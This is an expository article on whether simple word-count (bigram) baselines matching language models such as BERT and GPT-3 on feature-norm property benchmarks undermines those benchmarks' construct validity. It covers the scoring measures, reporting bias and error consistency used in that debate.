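# Word-count baselines and the validity of commonsense property benchmarks

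## Commonsense property tests, language models and word counts

A commonsense property benchmark tests whether a computer system can identify the properties people ascribe to everyday things, such as lemons being yellow or knives being sharp. Most of these systems are language models, programs trained on large collections of text to predict words. Researchers often compare the model with a count baseline, a much simpler system that ranks properties only by how often each one occurs with a given noun in a text collection. On several property benchmarks, the count baseline has tied with language models from 2018 to 2022, meaning that it scored about as well as they did. These models were transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all language models since.

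A benchmark can compare a language model with a word-count baseline on a noun such as "strawberry". The answer key lists adjectives that people give for strawberries. The language model assigns a probability to each candidate adjective in the sentence "Strawberries are ___", while the baseline ranks them by how often phrases such as "red strawberry" and "wild strawberry" occur in text. Both methods produce a ranking of adjectives, so the same formulas can score both against the key.

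### Feature norms

The answer key comes from feature norms, which are lists of properties that participants wrote down for given concepts. Psychologists have collected these norms since the 1970s to study how people organise what they know. Each participant sees a noun and lists how the thing looks or feels, what people use it for, and other facts about it. The researchers then merge different wordings of the same property and count how many people gave each one.

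The psychologist Ken McRae and colleagues published the most widely used set in 2005. It covers 541 concepts and draws on 725 participants, according to *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly* (Apidianaki and Garí Soler, 2021), which used it to test a language model. Participants filled in a form with ten blank lines for each concept. The entry for "duck" includes "is a bird", "quacks", "has feathers" and "hunted by people" (reprinted in *Domain Embeddings for Generating Complex Descriptions of Concepts in Italian Language*, 2024). *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) still uses the McRae norms. It takes the number of people, out of 30, who listed a feature such as "cool" for "cucumber", and compares that number with the preferences of current language models.

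*The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms* (Devereux, Tyler and colleagues, 2013) describes a second large set, from the University of Cambridge. It covers 638 concepts and 123 participants, with 30 people answering for each concept. The article appeared online in December 2013 and in the journal's 2014 volume, so later papers usually cite it as 2014. McRae and colleagues kept a property only if at least five of 30 participants had written it, while the Cambridge group published every property that two or more people gave and let users choose the cutoff. In the first tally for "turtle", 23 people wrote "has a shell", eight wrote "is green" and two wrote "is graceful", so a cutoff of five would keep "is green" but drop "is graceful".

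Merging the wordings also takes judgement. The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain's *Property Norms* page gives the example of "apple", for which "tastes good", "is delicious" and "is yummy" all count as "is tasty".

Only part of this material fits a sentence like "Strawberries are ___", so Apidianaki and Garí Soler kept the properties consisting of "is" and a single adjective. This left 509 of the McRae nouns and 1,592 noun-adjective pairs, about three per noun. In *Visualizing the Obvious*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) used the same selection, which has 209 different adjectives, and made a similar one from the Cambridge norms, with 400 adjectives and between six and seven correct ones per noun. The answer key for a typical noun is therefore very short, and for "strawberry" it might be red, sweet and juicy (an illustration, not the actual entry).

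A short key leaves out many adjectives that are true of a noun. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* that people who list features from memory write down only a fraction of what they know. Most participants mention a long neck for giraffes and swans and for little else, yet when asked directly, most agree that a beer bottle and a cello have long necks too. Suresh and colleagues collected about 20 features per concept from human lists. They then had two language models check every remaining pair of concept and feature, which raised the average to about 700. Some of those additions are surely mistakes, but the models agreed well with people on a sample of pairs for which all the human judges gave the same answer.

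### Cloze probes

A cloze probe is a fill-in-the-blank sentence that shows what a language model predicts without any training on the task itself. How naturally a model handles the blank depends on how it was trained. A masked language model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, is trained to predict hidden words in a passage from the words on both sides. BERT's training text was a collection of books and the English Wikipedia. A left-to-right model such as OpenAI's GPT-2 predicts each word only from the words before it. The difference matters little when the blank is at the end of the sentence, because a left-to-right model can continue from "Strawberries are".

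To turn predictions into a ranking, Yang and colleagues fixed the list of candidates in advance. Every adjective that the norms contain for any noun is a candidate for every other noun, so "strawberry" competes for "red" and "juicy" against the adjectives of ambulances and turtles. The score of an adjective is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it in the blank:

score(red) = log P(red | "Strawberries are ___")

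Models split rarer words into pieces, such as "colorful" into "color" and "ful", and a split word's score is the average over its pieces. Sorting the candidates by score gives the model's ranking. Apidianaki and Garí Soler instead let BERT answer from its whole vocabulary, which is harder because any word can rank near the top.

The wording of the test sentence has a large effect on a model's score, so a low score on one template is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Yang and colleagues tried eleven templates on 50 nouns set aside for this purpose. The larger version of BERT placed 17.3% of the correct adjectives among its first ten answers with sentences of the form "a motorcycle is ___", and 27.3% with "most motorcycles are ___". Apidianaki and Garí Soler also got better answers from plural sentences and suspect the reason is that these are more natural English, since "apples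 are red" is more than three times as frequent as "an apple is red" in Google's word counts.

Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-3, a much larger left-to-right model from 2020. They had only limited access to it and could not rank the candidates by probability, so they prompted it for ten adjectives per noun after one worked example, "kiwi". For "strawberry", its list began with tart, acidic, sweet, juicy and smooth, which are the first five words of the kiwi example. It gave the same five words in the same order for 19 other nouns, including "cap" and "cape". GPT-3 probably copied these words from the example, so its answer for "strawberry" is poor evidence of what it had learned about the fruit, even though some of the words fit.

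### Bigram counts

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words, and a bigram has two. Google has published tables of n-gram frequencies from about a trillion words of web text, gathered around 2006, and these tables supply the counts for the best-known baselines. For each candidate adjective, Yang and colleagues looked up the frequency of the adjective followed by the noun, such as "red strawberry", and sorted the candidates by that number. A pair that does not occur in the table gets a zero. There is no sentence, no template and no learning. (Other formulas, such as pointwise mutual information, also correct for how common each word is by itself.)

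The table below sets the two rankings side by side for eight candidates. All its numbers are invented for illustration.

| Adjective | In the answer key | Count before "strawberry" | Rank by count | Model probability | Rank by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wild | no | 900 | 1 | 0.01 | 7 |
| red | yes | 600 | 2 | 0.12 | 1 |
| fresh | no | 500 | 3 | 0.04 | 5 |
| sweet | yes | 300 | 4 | 0.08 | 3 |
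| ripe | no | 250 | 5 | 0.05 | 4 |
| juicy | yes | 120 | 6 | 0.03 | 6 |
| delicious | no | 40 | 7 | 0.10 | 2 |
| wooden | no | 0 | 8 | 0.0001 | 8 |

### Scoring a ranking

Top-K accuracy (A@K), one of three common measures, is the share of nouns for which at least one correct property is among the system's K highest-ranked answers. For a single noun, it is either 1 or 0. For "strawberry", the count baseline ranks "wild" first, so its A@1 is 0, while the model ranks "red" first, so its A@1 is 1. Both systems have a correct adjective in their top five, so A@5 is 1 for each.

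Recall at K, or R@K, is the proportion of a noun's correct properties that appear among the first K answers, averaged over all nouns. The baseline's first five answers include red and sweet but not juicy, so its R@5 is 2/3. The model's first five include the same two properties in different positions, so its R@5 is also 2/3.

Mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, takes the exact positions into account. Each correct property contributes one divided by its rank, and Yang and colleagues average over all the correct properties:

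- count baseline: (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6) / 3 ≈ 0.31
- language model: (1/1 + 1/3 + 1/6) / 3 = 0.50

A perfect ranking, with the three correct adjectives in the first three places, would score only (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 ≈ 0.61, so an MRR that looks low may partly reflect the number of correct answers per noun. Apidianaki and Garí Soler count only the first correct answer. Under their definition, the baseline would score 0.50 here and the model 1, so MRR figures from different papers are comparable only if the definitions match.

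In this example, the two systems tie on A@5 and R@5 but differ clearly on A@1 and MRR, so whether a comparison ends in a tie can depend on the measure.

None of the three measures makes up for correct answers missing from the answer key. Apidianaki and Garí Soler asked two linguistics graduates to judge BERT's answers for 90 nouns. BERT's first answer was in the key for 15 of the nouns, but both judges accepted it for 39. The judges often disagreed, since it is not obvious whether an adjective names a property of a thing or a state it is sometimes in.

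### Reporting bias, concreteness and construct validity

Reporting bias is the tendency of text to leave out the obvious and mention the unusual. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), found "murdered" 2.8 million times in Google's word counts, against 610,000 for "hugged" and 391,000 for "blinked", although people blink far more often than they murder. They explain that speakers leave out what the listener already knows, so they rarely say that a pencil is yellow but may well say that it is blue.

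Reporting bias also affects the properties in feature norms. For "ambulance", Yang and colleagues list the adjectives loud, white, fast, red, large and orange from the McRae norms. "White ambulance" occurs 687 times in Google's counts and "large ambulance" 283 times, but "loud ambulance" and "orange ambulance" do not occur. "Old ambulance" occurs 1,725 times and "independent ambulance" 457 times. If the candidates were these eight adjectives plus "modern" (314) and "efficient" (294), the baseline would rank "old" first and "white" second. This noun would count as a success under A@5, although only one of its six correct properties is in the first five. Language models also learn from text, so reporting bias affects them unless they can infer unstated properties from the rest of their training text.

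Concreteness is a human rating of how directly a word's meaning can be experienced through the senses. The standard English ratings cover about 37,000 words, each rated by at least 25 people (*Machine individuality*, 2026). For "dandelion", the most concrete adjective in the McRae norms is "yellow" and the least concrete is "annoying". Yang and colleagues expected text to be a poorer source of concrete adjectives than of less concrete ones, because a speaker and a listener can both see that a dandelion is yellow.

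Construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects the ability the test's designers say it measures. For a property benchmark, that ability is knowing what things are like. A shortcut is a way of getting the right answer without that ability, and it weakens the link between score and knowledge. For example, a system may rank "red" first for "strawberry" only because the two words often appear together.

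A count baseline only measures how often words occur together. If it ranks the adjectives for several hundred nouns about as well as a language model does, the model may have learned little more than which words go together, or the benchmark may be too coarse to show what else the model has learned.

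## Where word counts matched language models

Word counts most clearly matched language models in two studies of the same 509 nouns in the McRae norms. Apidianaki and Garí Soler let BERT answer with any word in its vocabulary, and the wording of the test sentence determined whether BERT or the counts did better. Yang and colleagues had most of their systems rank a fixed list of adjectives. The counts did about as well as BERT, but the result for other models depended on the measure and the dataset.

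### Answers from an open vocabulary

Apidianaki and Garí Soler tested BERT-base and BERT-large with eleven templates. Their count baseline took every word that occurs directly before the noun in Google's tables, removed punctuation and function words such as "the", and sorted the rest by frequency. They scored the models and the baseline by top-1, top-5 and top-10 accuracy.

Without a list of candidates, the baseline also ranks words that are not adjectives, such as "kitchen" in "kitchen knife", although the answer key contains only adjectives. BERT has less of this problem because a blank after "are" usually calls for an adjective, and most of its answers were adjectives.

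BERT-large did best with sentences of the form "most balloons are ___", which gave a correct property among the first ten answers for 287 of the 509 nouns (56.4%). BERT-base succeeded on 222 nouns (43.6%) with its best template, "balloons are usually ___". The count baseline succeeded on fewer nouns than BERT-large with its best template, but on more than BERT-large with "a balloon is usually ___" or "a balloon can be ___". After "can be", BERT often produced a past participle, as in "a balloon can be inflated", instead of a descriptive adjective.

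A researcher who had tried only one of those two singular templates would have concluded that word counts beat BERT. But the 56.4% figure is the best of eleven attempts on the test nouns themselves, while the baseline had only one.

The answer key was also incomplete. The two linguistics graduates judged only BERT's answers, so it is unclear which system's score a fuller key would have raised more.

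The same paper includes an experiment in which BERT's answers resembled a count of single words. Apidianaki and Garí Soler put the blank at the start of the sentence, as in "___ bananas are healthy", and had BERT rank "all", "most" and "some". In an earlier dataset, three people had labelled how many members of each class have each property. If BERT had learned these proportions, it should rank "all" higher for properties that nearly every member has, and "some" higher for the rest.

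BERT-base ranked "all" above "some" for 56% of the properties that nearly every member has, and for about 66% of the less widely shared properties, where "some" was the better answer. Both figures cover only sentences for which the two words were among BERT-base's top ten answers. BERT-large's results were nearly the same. "All" is more frequent than "some" in Google's counts, and Apidianaki and Garí Soler conclude that BERT largely followed the words' general frequency.

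### Ranking a fixed list of adjectives

Yang and colleagues' fixed lists contained only adjectives, so they avoided stray words. Besides the McRae and Cambridge norms, they used Memory Colors, a set of 109 nouns that each have one typical colour out of eleven. The table gives their results in per cent. RoBERTa is a Facebook model with BERT's design and more training.

| System | McRae A@1 | McRae A@5 | McRae R@10 | Cambridge A@1 | Cambridge A@5 | Cambridge R@10 | Colours A@1 | Colours A@3 |
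|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google bigrams | 23.4 | 65.2 | 47.7 | 27.9 | 72.1 | 30.3 | 44.0 | 69.7 |
| BERT-large | 27.3 | 60.3 | 43.6 | 31.4 | 72.1 | 29.2 | 44.0 | 67.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 24.6 | 63.1 | 46.3 | 34.1 | 79.1 | 34.8 | 48.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-2-large | 22.0 | 60.7 | 42.9 | 35.6 | 77.0 | 32.4 | 44.0 | 67.9 |
| GPT-3 | 37.9 | 61.5 | 44.2 | 47.0 | 72.2 | 29.7 | 74.3 | 84.4 |

On the McRae norms, BERT-large's first answer was correct for about 139 nouns and the baseline's for about 119. But the baseline had a correct answer among its first five for about 332 nouns, compared with about 307 for BERT-large. Their mean reciprocal ranks were almost identical, at 0.194 for BERT-large and 0.192 for the baseline. Both did far better than a random order, whose first answer was correct for 1% of nouns.

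GPT-3's first answer was correct for about 193 nouns, 74 more than the baseline's. Yet with five answers it succeeded on slightly fewer nouns than the baseline, perhaps partly because it wrote its own adjectives instead of ranking the list, so a true answer counted only if it matched a word in the key. It also repeated answers. For "bluejay", it answered blue, small, blue, blue and blue. GPT-3's A@5 therefore probably understates what it had learned, and its apparent tie with the baseline is weaker evidence than BERT's that word counts can match a language model.

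The baseline did worse on the Cambridge norms. It still tied with BERT-large at A@5, but RoBERTa-large and GPT-2-large beat it on all three measures in the table, by two to eight percentage points. Yang and colleagues suggest that the longer list of adjectives made the ranking harder. They also found that 26% of the noun-adjective pairs in the Cambridge norms do not occur in Google's bigram table, compared with 15% for the McRae norms. The baseline ranks the correct adjective in such a pair below every adjective that occurs even once with the noun.

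On Memory Colors, the baseline, BERT-large and GPT-2-large each gave the right colour first for 48 of the 109 nouns. RoBERTa-large managed only five more, while GPT-3 was right for 81. The tie on this dataset therefore holds for the three smaller language models but clearly not for GPT-3. (Word counts also roughly matched language models on CoDa, another colour test.)

Yang and colleagues also tested GloVe, a 2014 method that uses co-occurrence counts to give each word a list of numbers, so that words from similar contexts get similar numbers. They ranked the adjectives by their similarity to the noun. GloVe scored well below the bigram baseline on all three datasets, with an A@1 of only 16.3% and an A@5 of 42.2% on the McRae norms. This suggests that the bigram baseline does well because it counts adjectives directly before the noun, and that a looser association between the words is much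 less informative.

### Properties of nearly all members or only some

The overall tie on the McRae norms combines two different results. Yang and colleagues split the answer key by the labels from the "all" and "some" experiment. One part has 785 pairs in which the adjective fits all or most members of the class, such as "red" for strawberries. The other has 807 pairs in which it fits fewer, such as "delicious". The table gives the percentage of correct adjectives that each system placed in its first ten answers (R@10).

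| System | Properties of nearly all members | Properties of fewer members |
|---|---|---|
| Google bigrams | 36.5 | 58.8 |
| BERT-large | 39.4 | 48.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| GPT-2-large | 37.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-3 | 49.7 | 39.4 |

For properties that fewer members have, the bigrams beat every language model by at least ten points. For properties that nearly all members have, every language model beat the bigrams, GPT-2-large by less than one point and GPT-3 by 13.

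Yang and colleagues attribute the baseline's results to reporting bias, which favours properties that only some members of a category have. If a benchmark is meant to test knowledge of what things are usually like, the first column is closer to its purpose, and word counts do not score highest in that column.

GPT-3's answers suggest that it also relied less on common word pairs. On the McRae norms, pairs of a noun and one of GPT-3's first five adjectives occurred about 2,800 times on average in Google's table, compared with 7,600 for BERT-large. Some of this difference may only reflect BERT's tendency to produce common adjectives. RoBERTa-large showed a similar tendency, giving the same five answers (male, healthy, white, black and small) for "mittens" and "penguin".

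### Typicality

Word counts did somewhat worse in a test of typicality, the degree to which people regard something as a good example of its category. Most people find a robin more typical of birds than a penguin. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021), in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, used human ratings of 565 items in ten categories, including birds, furniture and tools. For each item, they measured how strongly a model expected the name of the category:

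log P(bird | "A robin is a")

They compared transformers with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four words before it using counts from English Wikipedia. When a five-word sequence is missing from its data, the model falls back on shorter ones. The sentence "A robin is a bird" has five words, so it fits within the model's five-word window.

The transformers' scores had rank correlations of 0.24 to 0.41 with the human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The 5-gram model, which is based on word counts, had the lowest correlation, but it was only slightly below four of the transformers, including compressed versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Larger transformers generally had higher correlations, except in one model family, so their lead over the word counts was usually wider.

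In a second test, Misra and colleagues gave the models an invented fact about one item, such as "Robins can dax", followed by "All birds can dax". People are more willing to extend a new fact to a whole category if the fact concerns a typical member. The transformers showed this effect moderately, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.45. The 5-gram model gave constant scores because these sentences are too long for it to connect the item with the conclusion. This shows that a model using only the previous four words cannot do the task, but counts of "robin" and "bird" over longer passages might do better.

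### How the researchers explained their results

The researchers mostly concluded that the language models were weak, and did not argue that the benchmarks were invalid. Apidianaki and Garí Soler wrote that BERT has only "marginal knowledge" of noun properties, mainly because texts rarely state such facts. They also criticised the test, since a blank can have several correct answers that the norms lack, and people might have listed different properties if they had filled in the same sentences as BERT. They called for more flexible tests, but they were concerned that the norms might miss what BERT had learned, not that word counts could produce a good score.

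They also trained BERT on a related task, judging whether an adjective adds information to a sentence. "Red lobster" adds little to "lobster", for example, while "red car" adds something to "car". BERT's accuracy was 91.2%, above the 87.3% of an earlier neural network, and Apidianaki and Garí Soler took this as evidence that BERT can use knowledge of properties after training. However, a rule that gave each adjective its most common answer in the training data, whatever the noun, was right 92.2% of the time. BERT was slightly better at finding the less common answer, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.70 against 0.68. A high score on this task therefore requires little knowledge of particular nouns.

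Yang and colleagues noted that the bigram baseline was as good as or better than large language models on the McRae norms. They reasoned that text omits many visible properties that pictures could supply, so they combined RoBERTa-large with CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a picture fits a description, and gave CLIP ten pictures of each noun from the web. The version that relied on predicted concreteness ratings had an A@1 of 39.9% and an A@5 of 75.8% on the McRae norms, compared with 23.4% and 65.2% for the bigrams. This partly supports their view, since a system with more information scored clearly higher than the counts.

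Misra and colleagues concluded that text alone is not enough to learn typicality as people judge it. They gave the 5-gram result more weight than the other two papers gave their baselines. They thought simple word-sequence statistics could account for a considerable part of the agreement between transformers and people.

### Newer models

No published study appears to rerun a count baseline on property norms against models from 2025 or 2026. Since GPT-3 already had a clear lead at A@1, current models would probably beat the bigrams on that measure. Their results on A@5 or recall are harder to predict, since a short answer key can mark many true adjectives as wrong.

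*The Missing Minimal Pair* has the nearest test of newer models on the McRae norms. It covers nine model variants, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS-20B, and twelve pairs of opposite properties. The score measures how well a model's preferences between sentences such as "The oven is hot" and "The oven is cold" separate the nouns that people call hot from those they call cold. All nine variants did well. But choosing between two opposites is much easier than ranking 209 adjectives, and the paper compares the models with random guessing. Counting occurrences of "hot oven" and "cold oven" might also give the right answer in many cases.

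Other recent work uses people as the standard of comparison. For example, *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compares the properties language models list for abstract nouns with those people listed in two earlier studies.

A recent tie between counts and language models comes from medicine. Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Clues*, used 719 exam questions that describe a patient and offer five possible diagnoses. GPT-4o first extracted about five findings from each description, such as "double vision" and "drooping eyelid". The baseline then scored each diagnosis d by how often it occurs near each finding x in a large text collection:

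score(d) = Σ log(C(d, x) + 0.001) − (k − 1) · log(C(d) + 0.001)

Here C(d, x) is the number of times the diagnosis and the finding occur within 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each other, C(d) is the number of times the diagnosis occurs, and k is the number of findings. The second term corrects for common diseases, which occur near almost everything.

The baseline answered 46.7% of the questions correctly using the training text of OLMo 7B, an open language model from 2024, while OLMo itself answered 44.1% correctly. With an open reconstruction of the training text of LLaMA 65B, a 2023 model from Meta, the baseline scored 44.5% and LLaMA scored 47.0%. Random guessing would score 20%. The baseline does not rely only on counting, because another language model extracted the findings. But when a weaker model extracted them, the baseline's accuracy on OLMo's text fell only to 44.0%.

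Jia and colleagues also checked whether the two methods succeeded on the same questions. The baseline and OLMo were both right on 24.8% of them, only slightly more than the 20.6% expected if their successes were unrelated. The baseline alone was right on another 21.9%, and OLMo alone on 19.3%. Because the two methods were often right on different questions, their similar scores do not show that OLMo chose its answers using the same word counts.

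## What a matching baseline says about a benchmark

A tie between word counts and a language model can seem to support three different claims:

- A system can pass the benchmark by counting words.
- The language model passes the benchmark by counting words.
- The benchmark does not measure commonsense knowledge.

When a word-count baseline matches a model's score, the tie directly shows only that counting words is enough to reach that score. On the McRae norms, for example, Google's bigrams could account for a model's A@1 of 23%, but not for GPT-3's 37.9%. The tie does not establish that the model itself counts words, because a total score does not reveal how a system reaches its answers. The claim about commonsense knowledge also assumes that word counts contain no such knowledge, which some researchers dispute.

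### Equal scores on different nouns

Two systems can have the same accuracy and still work very differently, as Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, argued about image recognition. Suppose that a benchmark has ten nouns and that word counts and a language model each get six right:

| Noun | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
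| Word counts | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – |
| Language model | – | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

The model and the word-count baseline each get six of the ten nouns right, but only two of these are the same, the smallest overlap possible (6 + 6 − 10 = 2). The model is right on nouns 7 to 10, where the baseline is wrong, so it cannot simply be reproducing the baseline's counts. It might still rely on other counts, such as how often two words occur in the same paragraph.

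Geirhos and colleagues measure this kind of overlap with error consistency, written κ (kappa). It compares the share of items on which two systems have the same result, both right or both wrong, with the share expected by chance. For systems with accuracies p₁ and p₂:

expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

With two accuracies of 60%, the expected share is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. The possible results for ten nouns are:

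| Both right | Both wrong | Same result | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 20% | −0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 40% | −0.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 60% | 0.17 |
| 5 | 3 | 80% | 0.58 |
| 6 | 4 | 100% | 1.00 |

A κ of 0 means the systems agree no more than chance predicts. Ten nouns are far too few to estimate κ reliably. Geirhos and colleagues, whose experiments used 160 or more images, simulated unrelated systems to find out how much κ varies by chance.

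On the medical exam questions, the word counts and OLMo were both right on 24.8% and both wrong on 34.0%, so they had the same result on 58.8%. The expected figure by chance is 50.4%, so κ is about 0.17.

The totals for the McRae norms don't show how many nouns the bigrams and BERT-large both succeed on. Under A@5, the bigrams succeed on about 332 nouns and BERT-large on about 307, so the overlap could be anywhere from about 130 to 307. If their successes were independent, they would share about 200.

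Error consistency (κ) is easiest to interpret when the model and the word-count baseline are equally accurate. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) explains that a difference in accuracy limits how high κ can go. If the model got nine of the ten nouns right and the baseline got six, κ could not exceed 0.29, even if the model got all six of those nouns right too.

A high κ would not prove that the model counts words. As Geirhos and colleagues point out, two sorting programs can produce identical lists by different steps. The model and the baseline could also agree because some nouns are easier than others for any method. In the McRae selection, 98 nouns have one correct adjective and 190 have four or more, so a system is more likely to place a correct adjective in its top five for the second group. Comparing κ among nouns with the same number of correct adjectives would remove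 this source of agreement.

### Whether language models follow the counts

Researchers can test more directly whether a model follows word counts by taking the counts from its own training text. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) counts sequences of one to five words in the training text of several families of models, then correlates the resulting probabilities with the models' own. Google's tables are a less direct source for BERT because it learned from different text.

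*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) applies a similar method to the verb tenses that OLMo2, a family of open models, predicts for different years. After the first stage of training, the cross-entropy between the smaller model's predictions and those of a co-occurrence model was 0.42 lower than for a random baseline. Cross-entropy measures the mismatch between two sets of probabilities. After the second stage, which used different text, it was only 0.21 lower. The counts therefore only partly described the model's behaviour. Even a close match would be ambiguous, because a model that had learned the facts would also agree with the counts wherever text reports those facts accurately.

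Reliance on counts may also change during training. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) tested models on speech addressed to children, paired with words for the surroundings. It measured how much these words helped a model predict the matching spoken words, and how well co-occurrence explained this benefit. In transformers, co-occurrence explained the benefit at first, but not the later improvements. In an LSTM, an older type of neural network, co-occurrence explained the benefit increasingly well, but the benefit grew little. This is evidence against assuming that a transformer relies only on counts, although matching words to surroundings is a different task from ranking adjectives.

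### Four explanations of a tie

The simplest explanation is that the score reflects surface statistics. The bigram baseline has no information that strawberries are fruit or that "red" is a colour, yet it matches BERT, so a model can reach BERT's score without such knowledge. Some of the models' answers also look like habits of wording. RoBERTa-large gave the same five adjectives for "owl" and "flamingo" (male, black, white, brown and healthy), omitting "pink". When Yang and colleagues combined RoBERTa with BERT or GPT-2, the first answers became only slightly more accurate, which they attribute to the similarity of text-based models' outputs. One would expect this result if the models had all learned much the same word associations.

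A second explanation is that word counts contain real information about the world, so both systems have some of it. People write "yellow lemon" more often than "purple lemon" partly because lemons are yellow. Nava and Wyart (2026) show in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* that such counts can also reflect how concepts are organized. They started from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific, such as from "organism" to "animal" to "bird". Words close together in this tree co-occur more often than their separate frequencies predict. For a small tree of organisms, the fitted strength of this association falls to about 29% of its previous value with each further step between two words.

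Nava and Wyart proved that, in an idealised tree, this pattern alone makes the main differences between word vectors follow the categories. The broadest division separates animals from plants, and the next ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found the same pattern in vectors calculated from real co-occurrence counts and in Gemma 2B, a Google language model. Their theory does not cover how transformers learn, and they left out ambiguous words.

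Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, found geographic information in word vectors that give each word the same list of numbers in every context. He averaged the vectors of the words in a place's name and used the average to predict its latitude and longitude. The predictions explained 50% to 59% of the variation among about 7,000 places not used to train the predictor, compared with 88% to 91% for predictions from the internal states of Llama 2, a language model from Meta. When he used vectors for particular places rather than for the words in their names, the result matched that of Pythia-2.8B, a smaller language model.

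Barenholtz takes this as a warning, because researchers had treated such predictions as evidence that language models build an internal model of the world. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) makes a similar point, that co-occurrence counts already contain a rough model of parts of the world before any network learns from them. On both accounts, the information is in the counts. Whether to call that information knowledge depends partly on how the word is defined, which a tie can't settle. The evidence is also indirect for property benchmarks. GloVe's vectors, which come from co-occurrence counts, ranked adjectives much worse than the bigrams did.

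The researchers who ran the tests mostly favoured a third explanation, that the benchmark is sound and the models were weak because text omits obvious facts. On this view, word counts and language models tie because both are based on the same incomplete source, and their low scores accurately reflect what both are missing. The colour results support this. CLIP, which works from pictures, ranked the right colour first for 92 of the 109 nouns in Memory Colors, against 48 each for the bigrams and BERT-large.

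However, missing visual information does not explain all the low scores. On the McRae norms, CLIP's first answer was correct for 28.5% of the nouns, only about one point more than BERT-large's. On the Cambridge norms, CLIP's first five answers included a correct adjective for 63.0% of the nouns, well below the bigrams' 72.1%. Pictures help little with properties such as "expensive", and the answer keys contain many of these.

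Finally, the tie may have come from small models and lenient scoring. BERT-large has 345 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while GPT-3 has 175 billion and had a clear lead in first answers. Under A@5, a system can miss most of a noun's correct adjectives and still succeed, so a tie is weak evidence that two systems have equal abilities.

### What each explanation predicts

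These explanations predict different results in four kinds of comparison. The first uses held-out data, with nouns, properties or word pairs that a system did not see in training. The second uses control items, which are changed so that a shortcut no longer works, for example by making the wrong answers as common in text as the right one. The third compares larger models with smaller ones, and the fourth compares more concrete properties with less concrete ones.

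| Explanation | Held-out data | Control items | Larger models | Concreteness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score reflects surface statistics | Scores fall for word pairs that are rare or absent in text | Scores fall when right and wrong answers are equally common | Any lead disappears against counts from the model's own training text | Both systems fail on properties that text rarely mentions, concrete or not |
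| Word counts carry knowledge | Systems using counts still do well on new nouns, because similar things have similar counts | Counts corrected for word frequency still favour the right answer | Models and counts both improve with more text | Scores depend on how clearly text distinguishes the property |
| Text omits the obvious | Systems using only text stay weak on visible properties of new nouns | Even fair wrong answers leave these systems weak | More text brings slow gains, and pictures bring larger ones | Systems using only text do worst on concrete properties |
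| Small models and lenient scoring caused the tie | Larger models lead most on pairs that are absent in text | Larger models resist common wrong answers better than counts do | Larger models lead clearly under strict scoring | Larger models lead on concrete and less concrete properties |

Poor scores on concrete properties could mean that text lacks the information or that the model fails to use it. Adding pictures helps to separate these explanations, because it should improve the scores only if information was missing. Success on word pairs absent from text would be strong evidence that the model doesn't merely repeat pair frequencies, although the model might still copy the answer for a similar noun.

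The explanations can also be true together. Surface statistics might explain much of the score for properties that only some members of a category have, where the bigrams did best, but much less of the score for properties that nearly all members have.

### Validity for a particular use

What a tie implies about a benchmark's validity depends on the claim being made, because the same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) links construct validity to the claims that a score supports.

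The answer key comes from people's own lists, so the score directly measures agreement with human associations, and it remains largely valid for that purpose even when word counts tie with a model. If researchers want to predict which words people will write down for "strawberry", word counts that score well are a good method that needs little compute. But if they want to show that a model has knowledge beyond what word counts supply, a score that word counts can match is not enough evidence.

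The idea that validity belongs to an interpretation or use of a score comes from the psychologists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares it with two other accounts. One, from Denny Borsboom and colleagues in 2004, holds that a test is valid only if the ability exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. On that account, it matters a great deal whether a model reaches its answers by counting, because counting, rather than the intended ability, would then cause the score.

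Freiesleben prefers Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's 1955 account. They define an ability by its expected relations to other abilities and to test results, and validate a test by checking whether its scores show those relations. He thinks this account suits language models because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an inner attribute.

When results conflict with the theory, the test, the theory, or both may be wrong. Freiesleben recommends doubting the benchmark first, since benchmark design in machine learning is still immature. When a word-count baseline ties with a model, this means checking for surface cues and lenient scoring before concluding that word counts contain commonsense knowledge. This order of investigation is sensible, but it doesn't show which explanation is true.

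Many benchmark papers give readers little help with such questions. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 conference articles from 2018 to 2024 for new language model benchmarks, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that met their criteria. Of these, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

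The review ends with a checklist of eight recommendations:

- define what the benchmark measures
- measure only that
- choose representative items
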